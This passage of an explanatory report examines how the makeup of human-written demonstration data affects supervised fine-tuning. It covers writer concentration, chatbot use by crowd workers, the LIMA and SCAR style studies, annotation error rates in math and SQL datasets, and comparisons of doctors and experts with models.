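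The effective number also determines how much a dataset's quality depends on who happened to be hired. If writers' average scores have a standard deviation of σ, the pool's average has a standard deviation of σ/√*N*<sub>eff</sub>, which is 0.16σ for 40 writers who contribute equally but 0.36σ in the concentrated case. Since long responses may count for more in training, a developer may want to compute each writer's share from tokens as well as from responses.

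The 2019 datasets were at least as uneven. Even if everyone outside the top five had contributed equally, the effective number of writers would have been about 10 for CommonsenseQA, 12 for OpenBookQA and 67 for MNLI. Seeing a sample of a writer's questions also helped the model most with that writer's other questions in CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. But MNLI had at least 36 times as many examples as either, so the difference may be due to its size rather than to how evenly its writers contributed.

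### What is known about demonstrations

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these tests on demonstrations for an assistant, and the older results don't carry over directly. In the 2019 study, the model read the writer's text and chose an answer. In SFT, the writer's text is the target, so the model is trained to reproduce the writer's habits. This makes the model more likely to learn them, but they may do less harm, since an answer in a recognisable style can still be good.

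The closest test at an AI developer used comparisons of model outputs, not written demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. The gap is probably real, since the reported uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.9 points, but its small size suggests that people who worked from the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room judged outputs in similar ways.

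The test shows little about how the labelers write, because a labeler who picks one of two model outputs adds a preference to the data but none of their own phrasing. Two people can agree about which paragraph on the Statue of Liberty is better and still write very different paragraphs. The test also can't detect a preference that all five groups share.

*Llama 2* reports that using written SFT responses from different annotation platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different downstream model performance". It doesn't give the size of the effect or explain how Meta measured it. Vendors differ in whom they hire, what they pay, and how they train and review writers. The prompts differ too, since the annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer in the example that the paper prints. The report is good evidence that the source of the data matters, but it doesn't show that individual writers'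 habits are the reason.

### How a campaign could measure the effect

A developer who knows who wrote each demonstration can train a classifier to identify the writer and test it on responses to new prompts. With 40 writers who contributed equally, random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. The developer should assign prompts to writers at random, because otherwise the classifier may identify the legal specialist by the legal vocabulary. A high score shows only that the writers are distinguishable, possibly by harmless differences such as a liking for short answers. The developer can also run the classifier on the tuned model's outputs. If the model has learned the mix of writers, the classifier should attribute outputs sampled at temperature 1 to each writer roughly in proportion to that writer's share of the data, apart from classification errors. If it attributes far more than that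 share to one writer, the model has probably picked up that person's habits too strongly.

A test split by writer checks whether the model has specialised in the writers it trained on. The developer holds out all the responses by some writers and a portion of those by the others, trains on the rest, and compares the loss on the two held-out sets. A higher loss on the new writers shows that the model fits the familiar writers' wording better, but not that its answers are worse. To find out whether they are, the developer would have to train models on different halves of the writers and ask people to rate the outputs.

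Scores from reviewers allow a third measurement, the share of variance due to the writer. The usual model writes the score of writer *i*'s *j*-th response as

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + e_{ij}, \qquad \text{share due to the writer} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where *μ* is the overall average, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how far writer *i*'s average lies from it, *e<sub>ij</sub>* is the variation among that writer's own responses, and the two σ² terms are the variances of *a* and *e*. Suppose that reviewers give scores from 1 to 7, that writers' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that each writer's responses have a standard deviation of 1 around that writer's average. The share due to the writer is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

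The raw averages would exaggerate this share. With ten scored responses per writer, chance alone adds 0.1 to the variance of the averages, so the developer would see about 0.35 instead of 0.25. Even if forty writers were equally good, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, enough to make some of them look clearly worse than others. The estimate also requires that writers get prompts of similar difficulty and that each reviewer scores a mix of writers, because otherwise hard prompts or a strict reviewer can make a good writer look bad.

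If differences between writers account for a large share of the variation in response quality, retraining or replacing a few writers would help. If the share is small, the same people are writing both the good and the bad responses, and selecting responses would work better than selecting writers.

### Habits that come from the guidelines

None of these measurements can detect a habit that every writer shares. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, traced some of these shared habits to the examples in the instructions. For each of 14 crowdsourced datasets, they found the most common word pattern in those examples and counted how often it appeared in the collected data. On average, 73% of the examples followed the pattern, as did 61% of the items that workers wrote.

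One part of the MC-TACO dataset tests common sense about how long things take. All of its sample questions used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected test questions, although "for how much time" would have worked too. In some datasets, the workers used a pattern even more often than it appeared in the sample questions. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to, about 36% of the sample questions asked for a name in the same form, compared with 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

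Parmar and colleagues tested whether people ask "how long" because it is the natural phrase. They compared the questions collected for MC-TACO and Quoref with and without examples in the instructions, and found that the dominant patterns were substantially less common without examples.

They also trained T5, a language model, in versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters. When trained on only the items that followed the pattern, the small version scored 8.6 points lower on items without it and the large version 4.4 points lower, averaged over the six datasets on which they tested both. With the full training data, the gaps shrank to 5.2 and about 1.5 points. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to such patterns, but these tests measured question answering, not whether a model would copy the pattern into its own writing.

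The sample answers in guidelines for demonstration writers probably have the same effect. If every sample answer begins by restating the question, many writers will likely do the same. The paper recommends showing each writer a different random selection from a growing pool of varied examples, and checking for repeated word patterns during collection. Adding more examples may not be enough, because the datasets where workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many of them. Varied examples will also make the writers' answers less alike, which may not suit a developer who wants a single house style.

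### Writers who paste chatbot text

Writers can also start to write alike without any instruction if they use the same chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts in June 2023. They trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study. It labelled 33% of the 46 new summaries as chatbot text with a strict threshold and 46% with a looser one. The true rate is very uncertain with so few summaries, but the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting.

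The next month, the team ran a larger study on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 720 workers to nine conditions. The estimated rate of chatbot use was 27.6% with no restrictions and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use chatbots and showed them the abstract as an image, which they could not copy as text. Asking workers afterwards was not very informative, because only 11 of the 31 people caught by strong evidence, such as text pasted along with parts of ChatGPT's web page, admitted using a chatbot.

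Later estimates vary widely with the platform and the method. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify chatbot-written answers to open survey questions. It flagged 31% of answers in three surveys from after ChatGPT's release, compared with 6% in four surveys from 2021, where every flag was presumably a false alarm. GPT-4 was much less reliable, flagging 42% of the 2021 answers. The researchers also generated their own chatbot answers to the questions and counted the survey answers that nearly matched them, which made up about 2% of the later answers and 0.2% of the earlier ones. The true rate is probably between 2% and 31%, since this second method misses text that the worker edited or obtained with a different prompt.

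For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded their keystrokes and pasting. They suspected chatbot use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but had no way to confirm which answers came from a chatbot. All the participants had approval ratings above 98%, so past approval is evidently a poor way to screen out chatbot use. They suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use AI. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to worse answers.

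Researchers often fail to notice when crowd workers submit chatbot text, or don't know what to do about it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text responses from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen chatbot text in their data, and 14 of the 44 noticed it because different workers' answers were so similar. Six kept such text without any special treatment.

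None of these studies covered people who write demonstrations for AI developers. Contract writers may have more to lose by using a chatbot than anonymous workers earning a dollar per task, but they write longer responses, so it would save them more time.

If writers paste in chatbot text, the chatbot in effect becomes another writer with a large share of the data. Suppose 40 equally productive writers take 30% of their responses from the same chatbot. The chatbot's share is 0.30 and each person's own share is 0.0175, so the effective number of writers falls from 40 to about 10, although the records still list 40 names. This calculation simplifies by treating all the chatbot's text as one style, but summaries from Prolific suggest that this is partly true. The summaries classified as chatbot-written scored 45.6% for similarity to one another, compared with 27.1% for the human ones.

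Pasting chatbot answers also turns random errors into systematic ones. Suppose that 25% of writers know the answer to a hard question and the rest make different mistakes, so greedy decoding gives the correct answer. If 30% of the responses now come from a chatbot that always gives the same wrong answer, the correct answer's share falls to 17.5% and greedy decoding gives the wrong one.

A reviewer who looks at one response at a time may prefer text pasted from a chatbot. In the Prolific study, summaries classified as chatbot-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those classified as human-written. Workers whom the researchers directly asked not to use a chatbot, and whose summaries were classified as human-written, kept fewer keywords than workers who had not been asked.

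## Does it help if all the answers share one style?

If writers differ widely, a developer can write a house style into the guidelines, have reviewers edit responses towards it, or keep only the responses that already fit. In theory, a single style makes training easier, because a model can reach a lower loss when the responses vary less. If every writer gave the same paragraph about the Statue of Liberty, the loss on that paragraph could fall to zero. But a lower loss does not guarantee better answers, so experiments are needed to tell whether a single style helps.

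Style here means layout, tone and length, and substance means whether an answer is correct and covers what the user asked. The two are hard to separate. Turning the paragraph into a bulleted list changes only its style, but cutting it to one sentence also removes the details about Eiffel and the pedestal.

### LIMA's 1,000 examples

The best-known argument for a single style comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, who ran SFT on a 65-billion-parameter Llama model with only 1,000 demonstrations. They proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one style, should be enough. They drew the set from these sources:

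| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit fiction | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

To keep the tone consistent, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" accepted only Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters with a score of at least 10. The researchers dropped answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, and removed links and images but kept lists and code. In the wikiHow articles, they replaced the usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer". They chose the Reddit stories by hand. In their own answers they aimed for the tone of a helpful assistant, often acknowledging the question before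 answering it, and they edited some of the 50 task examples to match.

The responses were uniform in tone but varied in length. The wikiHow articles made up a fifth of the examples but about half of the response tokens.

On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. These results were impressive in 2023 for so little data, but they don't show that the shared style was the reason.

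### What LIMA tested and what it asserted

Zhou and colleagues also ran three smaller experiments, training a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples. ChatGPT graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness, from 1 to 6.

To test quality, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored 3.83 and the unfiltered set 3.33. To test the diversity of prompts, the paper compared the filtered set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are also well written but all answer "how to" questions. The wikiHow model scored 3.49. To test quantity, the paper increased the filtered set from 2,000 to 32,000 examples, and the score stayed about the same.

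None of these experiments isolates the effect of style. The quality comparison removed the filters for quality and style together, so the half-point gain could come from better answers, more uniform ones, or both. The wikiHow articles probably share a more uniform layout than the Stack Exchange answers, yet training on them gave worse results. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to wikiHow's narrow range of prompts, but acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways.

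The direct claim about uniform style rests on a single remark by Zhou and colleagues, who write that in preliminary experiments, acknowledging the question and then answering it "generally improves model performance". They give no figures, and they did not test their hypothesis that this opening helps the model to reason step by step.

Later work also disputes the broader hypothesis. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the improvement from SFT follows a power law, and concluded that SFT teaches more than format, including some new knowledge.

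### How SCAR measures style

*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from GEM's, tested the effect of consistent style more directly. It divides style into two elements. Linguistic form is how a response is written regardless of its content, including function words, sentence structure, punctuation, headings and bullets. Instructional surprisal is how unexpected the content is, given the prompt. For example, when asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 predictably offers merge sort or quicksort, while a person might suggest stooge sort, a very inefficient method.

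They measure surprisal by perplexity under the pretrained model Llama 3 8B. Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss, so a response with a loss of 0.77 has a perplexity of about 2.2. They use six measures of linguistic form, including sentence length, punctuation and the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. A dataset is consistent if these numbers have a small standard deviation across its responses.

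Surprisal is arguably closer to substance than to style. When the researchers tried to predict it from other features of LIMA's responses, features of meaning had an average weight of 1.19 and features of form only 0.24.

LIMA's answers are less uniform than GPT-3.5's by these measures. The standard deviation of punctuation frequency was 63.7 across LIMA's responses and 9.3 across GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts.

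### Same prompts, different answers

To test whether consistency matters, Li and colleagues took prompts from LIMA and had chatbots write two alternatives to each human answer. For the rewritten version, a chatbot reworded the human answer while keeping its meaning. For the direct version, a chatbot answered the prompt without seeing the human answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set of 407 responses and had a larger Llama model compare the fine-tuned models' outputs with GPT-4's. They adjusted the win rate for length because automatic judges tend to favour longer answers.

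| Who wrote the training answers | Spread of type-token ratio | Spread of perplexity | Helpfulness / correctness | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.5 | 1.53 | 3.86 / 4.14 | 1.9% |
| GPT-3.5, rewriting them | 18.4 | 1.52 | 3.79 / 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5, directly | 16.1 | 0.64 | 3.91 / 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, directly | 14.2 | 0.38 | 3.29 / 3.48 | 6.2% |

The second row is the paper's best evidence that form matters by itself. Rewriting left the content about as surprising as before and no better by GPT-4's ratings, yet the win rate nearly doubled. But rewriting also made the answers more like a chatbot's, so the model may have gained from a style the judge liked rather than from consistency.

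The direct answers have a similar problem, since they were more predictable on average as well as more uniform. Mean perplexity fell from 4.42 for the human answers to 2.51 for GPT-3.5's. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that perplexity consistently predicted how well SFT worked across more than 1,000 trained models. The average level of surprise may therefore matter as much as its variation.

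The same experiment on 944 programming questions scored the models by running their code against tests. A model trained on the human answers solved 26.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 29.8% for one trained on GPT-3.5's rewritten answers and 31.0% for one trained on its direct answers. Training on Llama 2 13B's direct answers, which GPT-4 rated much less correct than the human ones (1.70 against 3.70), gave 26.4%. In programming, then, poor substance cancelled the gain from a consistent style. In the open-ended test, training on Llama 2 13B's answers gave the highest win rate in the table, even though those answers had the lowest quality ratings.

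### Selecting answers by style

SCAR is a program that scores each response and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Its training data contain a human answer, a GPT-3.5 rewrite and a direct GPT-3.5 answer for each prompt. The program learns to give the direct answer the highest score and the human answer the lowest, by reducing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(a,b)} \max\left(0,\; \alpha - R(x, y^a) + R(x, y^b)\right)$$

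where *R* is the score, *α* is a margin, and each pair (*a*, *b*) contains a response that should score higher and one that should score lower. If the margin is 1 and the program gives the direct answer 2.0 and the human one 1.5, the loss for that pair is 0.5, and it reaches zero when the gap is at least 1. A pair counts only if GPT-3.5 has rated both answers above a quality threshold. A second, smaller loss helps the program represent form and surprisal separately.

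SCAR scores how much a response resembles GPT-3.5's, so the selected responses are more alike. It doesn't measure consistency itself, which is a property of a whole dataset.

The researchers applied SCAR to 10,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset that people wrote, and to 10,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had generated under several different procedures. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the selected portion. The win rates against GPT-4, in per cent, were:

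| Training data | SCAR | Random | Longest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 50% | 2.24 | 2.03 | 1.46 |
| Human, 25% | 2.43 | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Human, 10% | 2.67 | 2.13 | 1.27 |
| Model-written, 50% | 5.56 | 2.61 | 6.29 |
| Model-written, 25% | 5.89 | 3.00 | 5.32 |
| Model-written, 10% | 6.61 | 2.38 | 6.61 |

The full sets scored 2.34 for human data and 3.64 for model-written data. On human data, the advantage over random selection was small, at 2.67% against 2.13%. The test had 2,500 prompts, so these rates correspond to about 67 and 53 wins, a difference that chance could easily produce. Choosing the responses with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.51%.

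The gain on model-written data is much larger, but choosing the longest responses matched or beat SCAR at two of the three sizes. Li and colleagues explain that one of the generating procedures produces longer answers, so choosing by length also selects a consistent style. It is equally possible that longer, more detailed answers are better training data regardless of style.

The programming experiments fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on data selected from 20,000 examples of each kind. With an eighth of the human-written data, chosen by SCAR, the model solved 29.9% of problems at the first attempt, averaged over four programming languages. That was better than selecting at random (28.1%) or taking the longest responses (28.4%), but worse than using the full set (31.5%). With half the data, SCAR reached 31.7%, about the same as the full set.

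When GPT-3.5 had written every answer directly, SCAR's lead over random selection mostly disappeared. This supports the researchers' explanation, since those answers had less variety in style to remove. It also means the method has the most to offer for human-written data, where the measured gains are modest.

### Graders that reward long or formatted answers

An evaluation can exaggerate the benefit of a style if the grader rewards that style regardless of substance. For example, ChatGPT's instructions for grading LIMA assign a 3 to a clear, complete answer that may lack detail, require detail for a 4, and require "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists" for the top score. Under that rubric, the one-sentence answer about the statue could get a 3 and the paragraph a 4 or 5, even for a tourist who only wanted a name.

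The filters for LIMA's data removed Stack Exchange answers under 1,200 characters and kept lists, so the filtered set probably taught the 7-billion-parameter model to write in the way the rubric rewards. This could explain part of the half-point gain. The rubric's layout requirement can't explain much, because it applies only at the top of the scale and the average scores were below 4. The preference for detail would affect many more answers. The crowd workers who compared LIMA with other models had no such rubric.

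SCAR's win rates are adjusted for length but not for layout. The top tenth of the Dolly data selected by SCAR had 0.60 layout features, such as bullets and headings, per sentence, compared with 0.25 in the full set. The standard deviation rose from 1.4 to 2.7, so the selected answers were more heavily formatted but less consistent by this measure. If the judge tends to score answers with bullets higher, some of SCAR's gain could come from formatting.

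A test can also penalise a style unfairly. Li and colleagues compared OLMo 7B trained on 320,000 mixed examples with versions trained on small subsets that SCAR selected. With 5,000 examples, the win rate rose from 3.9% to 5.6%, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 38.6% to 26.3%. The researchers scored MMLU by matching the model's text to the correct answer, so the drop may reflect different phrasing rather than less knowledge. Their summary, which averages each model's rank over five tests, puts the smaller sets ahead and does not show this drop.

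*StrategyBench* (2026) tests whether a model can write general strategies for solving tasks. SFT made the strategies more concise, more stable and better formatted, but the resulting answers were correct slightly less often.

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) reports that mixing two formats of mathematical solutions in a single stage of SFT made the model's output format unstable but left its mathematics largely intact. One format had long reasoning between fixed markers and a standard answer format, while the other looked like ordinary worked solutions. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks answers then restored a consistent format, and the first score in the results rose from 45.5 to 87.5. The paper attributes this gain to knowledge the model already had, but the extra training may also have improved its mathematics. Either way, consistency matters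 most when a program checks the answers, because they must be in a format it can read.

### What a single style costs

The first drawback is less variety. The narrowing that Klypa and Cherednichenko found after standard SFT also appeared in story continuations, where the overlap in wording rose from 11.4 to 22.5 for the Mistral model. They didn't vary how uniform the training style was, so this measures the effect of SFT in general. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that, of the models tested, Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning best matched the variation in human writing overall. In one comparison, some of the instruction-tuned version's texts had nearly the same style scores.

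SCAR's selection also lowered the type-token ratio of the training responses, a measure of vocabulary variety, from 23.4 in the full human-written set to 16.6 in the selected 2,500 examples. A second measure, which depends less on length, hardly changed (14.43 and 14.40), so the lower ratio may partly reflect longer responses. Li and colleagues measured the training text, not the tuned model's output.

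Training on a narrow set of formats can also leave a model unable to produce others reliably on request. LIMA at first did poorly when users specified a structure, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with certain sections. Adding six examples with formatting constraints greatly improved its answers, and it could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, though none of its training examples were marketing plans. The effect of safety training can also depend on style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that after tuning on one style, only safety examples in the same style fully preserved a model's safety.

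The other drawback of a single style is that some users want a different one. Suppose that 70% of people who ask about the statue want the sentence, 30% want the paragraph, and the prompt doesn't show which. A model that always gives the sentence suits 70% of them. One that copies a 70/30 mixture of writers suits only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% on average. So a single style is better when the prompt gives no clue about which one the user wants.

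If the prompt gives a clue, such as a mention of a school essay, a model can learn to match the length to the request and suit everyone, while the single style still fails 30% of people. *LIMIT* (2023) gives some support for this kind of variety, reporting that a mix of textbook-style and open-ended question-answering data gave the best results across both kinds of evaluation. Guidelines can set a consistent style for each type of request, so that all writers give short answers to factual questions and longer ones to requests for an explanation.

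## How often are the answers wrong, and do specialists do better?

Guidelines can set the length of an answer more easily than they can make it correct. To find out how accurate a set of demonstrations is, a developer needs an audit, in which someone checks a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Published audits of demonstrations for general assistants seem to be rare. The closest substitutes are checks of human-written answers to mathematics problems or database questions, where a checker can solve the problem again or run the query.

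### Error rates in mathematics and SQL

Each school math problem in GSM8K has the form of a demonstration, with a worked solution that a contractor wrote in ordinary language. According to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), different workers re-solved every problem, and the researchers repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a second check of a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. *KisMATH* (2025) compared the official answers to 1,000 test problems with those of OpenAI's model o3. The conflicts revealed 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions.

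In a text-to-SQL dataset, people write questions about a database in English, often with notes of background knowledge, and answer each one with a query in SQL, the standard database language. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited parts of two datasets, BIRD and Spider 2.0-Snow. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, audited a sample of BIRD's training set. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports corrections to BIRD's development set, which researchers use to test their systems.

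| Dataset | Items | Who checked | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after repairs | A subset | Other contractors, by re-solving | Conflicting final answers | 1.7% |
| GSM8K test set | 1,000 at random | Researchers, where o3 disagreed | Wrong answer or ambiguous question | 2.0% |
| BIRD development set | 1,534 | The *MCI-SQL* team | Question, note and query that do not match | 27% |
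| BIRD Mini-Dev, part of that set | 498 | SQL experts from Arcwise | Error in the question, note or query | 32% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | Jin and Zhu's team | Wrong query, wrong note or ambiguous question | 53% |
| BIRD training set | 2,500 at random | SQL experts for Zhu and Choi | Any failure on a 15-point checklist | 61% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 with public answers | Jin and Zhu's team | Wrong query, wrong note or ambiguous question | 63% |

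The error rates for BIRD's development set range from 27% to 53% on overlapping items, so they depend heavily on who is checking and how thoroughly. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent that ran test queries on the database and wrote a report on each item. Two researchers then independently checked every item the agent flagged, and on BIRD Mini-Dev they confirmed 83% of the flags. The three highest rates all come from one group at the University of Illinois, so they don't independently confirm each other.

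These rates also overstate how many of the responses are wrong. In BIRD's training set, Zhu and Choi corrected 52% of the queries, 26% of the questions and 18% of the notes, and only the query would be the response in a demonstration. They also used a strict checklist, which covers whether a query handles ties, duplicates and missing values properly. Some queries that fail on these points probably return the right result most of the time.

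GSM8K's error rate is low partly because each problem has a single final answer, which is easier to check, and because workers had already found and removed many conflicts between answers. But a solution can reach the right number through a faulty step, and the GSM8K paper acknowledges that subtle errors may be more common than 1.7%.

Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. The paragraph about the Statue of Liberty makes about seven claims. If each had a 1.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 11% of such paragraphs would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of one-sentence answers with two claims.

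### Why writers get answers wrong

Some writers misread the prompt, or write an answer that doesn't do what they intended. This seems to be the main problem in BIRD. *MCI-SQL* reports that the largest group of faulty items needed changes only to the query, and that the most common fault was a logical error, where the query's meaning doesn't match the question.

Other writers lack the knowledge the answer requires. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most students in grades 1 to 12. The note beside it equates this with "K-12", so the query wrongly includes kindergarten students. A specialist in American schools would probably not make this mistake, but BIRD covers 37 subject areas, and few writers or reviewers know them all.

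Writers can also fail to check a source. A question in Spider 2.0-Snow asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, in the Persian Gulf. The database function expects longitude first, but the writer gave latitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. The writer could have found the correct order in the function's documentation in a minute, with no knowledge of weather or geography.

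The effect of rushing is harder to see in finished answers, because a rushed writer and an ignorant one can make the same mistake. Time probably matters most for omissions. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), nurses and a doctor wrote example replies to patients' messages. They earned $50 for every ten replies, which the researchers expected to take an hour, and were asked what they would include if they had unlimited time. Each element of a good reply, such as a backup plan, had its own text box to remind them to include it.

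Sometimes the prompt causes the error. Nine of the 20 bad items that *KisMATH* describes were ambiguous questions, which even a more careful or knowledgeable writer could not have answered correctly.

Hiring specialists solves only part of the problem. It helps when writers lack knowledge, and specialists may interpret technical prompts better, but they can still rush, misremember facts or misread a question.

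### Errors that experts and reviewers missed

Experts also make mistakes, even when other experts check their work. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June revision corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. The June figure is higher, perhaps because it includes errors that were not fatal. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours to solve, and checking one properly can take about as much work as solving it.

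Many errors also remained in the SQL datasets after review. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind, and experts then reviewed the results. Jin and Zhu found errors in 63% of the Spider 2.0 examples they could check. The Spider 2.0 team had earlier corrected 45% of its examples in one round of validation and only 5% in the next, which suggested that few errors were left.

FrontierMath, Spider 2.0-Snow and BIRD's development set consist of test problems, not demonstrations. Test writers look for difficult questions, and most prompts in a demonstration campaign are probably easier, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to a whole campaign. They are more relevant to its hardest prompts, for which a developer is most likely to hire specialists.

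### Doctors compared with models

Specialists who make mistakes may still write better answers than anyone else, including a model. OpenAI tested this in medicine with HealthBench (2025), a set of 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,000 grading criteria created with 262 doctors from 60 countries. GPT-4.1 scores the answers and agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other.

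OpenAI also asked doctors to write answers, either alone or by revising a model's answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in tests from September 2024, doctors working alone scored lowest, and doctors who edited answers from the models of the time improved them. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors, which suggests that doctors could add less by revising them. The best OpenAI score rose from 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3 in April 2025.

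These scores cover completeness and communication as well as accuracy, so they are not error rates, and a short, correct answer can score lower than a longer one that covers more points. OpenAI notes that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which used questions about glucose-monitor data from people with diabetes, the model's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73. Raters gave the model's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58. The clinicians' scores also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.90 compared with 0.57.

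*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) later tested doctors under better conditions. Each task was matched with a doctor in the relevant specialty, who could search the web and take as long as necessary. The doctors scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Grok 4.2 scored 36.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0 and GPT-5.4 48.1. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT with a clinical search tool.

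OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. But Hicks and colleagues oversampled tasks that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, making them about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, and this should have helped the doctors in the comparison. Even with time and web access, the doctors did not come out ahead on this kind of scoring. Some of the gap may come from how well the doctors used their sources. In a subset of 355 cases for which three doctors had each named the correct sources, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited those sources more often than doctors did.

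If a model already scores higher than the doctors, training it to imitate their answers could lower its score. Doctors can still judge answers they would not have written. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that OpenAI turns their feedback into grading criteria.

### Experts on longer tasks

Experts did better on work that takes hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which involve producing files such as spreadsheets, slides and designs. The experts who did them had an average of 14 years of experience and had passed an interview, a training course and a quiz. Each task went through an average of five human reviews. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the human version with a model's without being told which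 was which, though a model's style sometimes gave it away.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human expert or better in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 won 39.0%, and GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5%. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they failed to follow the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, which may matter less for a text demonstration than for a slide deck.

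The choice of winner is uncertain, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Most often, the experts rated GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the human version.

Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks became longer. This may partly explain why doctors did worse against models than the GDPval experts did, since a medical chat answer is a short task. The GDPval results are for models from 2025, and the experts' lead has probably shrunk since.

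### True answers that the model did not know

A correct demonstration can still harm the model. Suppose a historian answers a question about a provincial bridge by naming an engineer who appears nowhere in the pretraining text. SFT then pushes the model to produce a name that nothing it learned earlier supports. Several researchers had conjectured that this teaches models to hallucinate, meaning to state false things with confidence.

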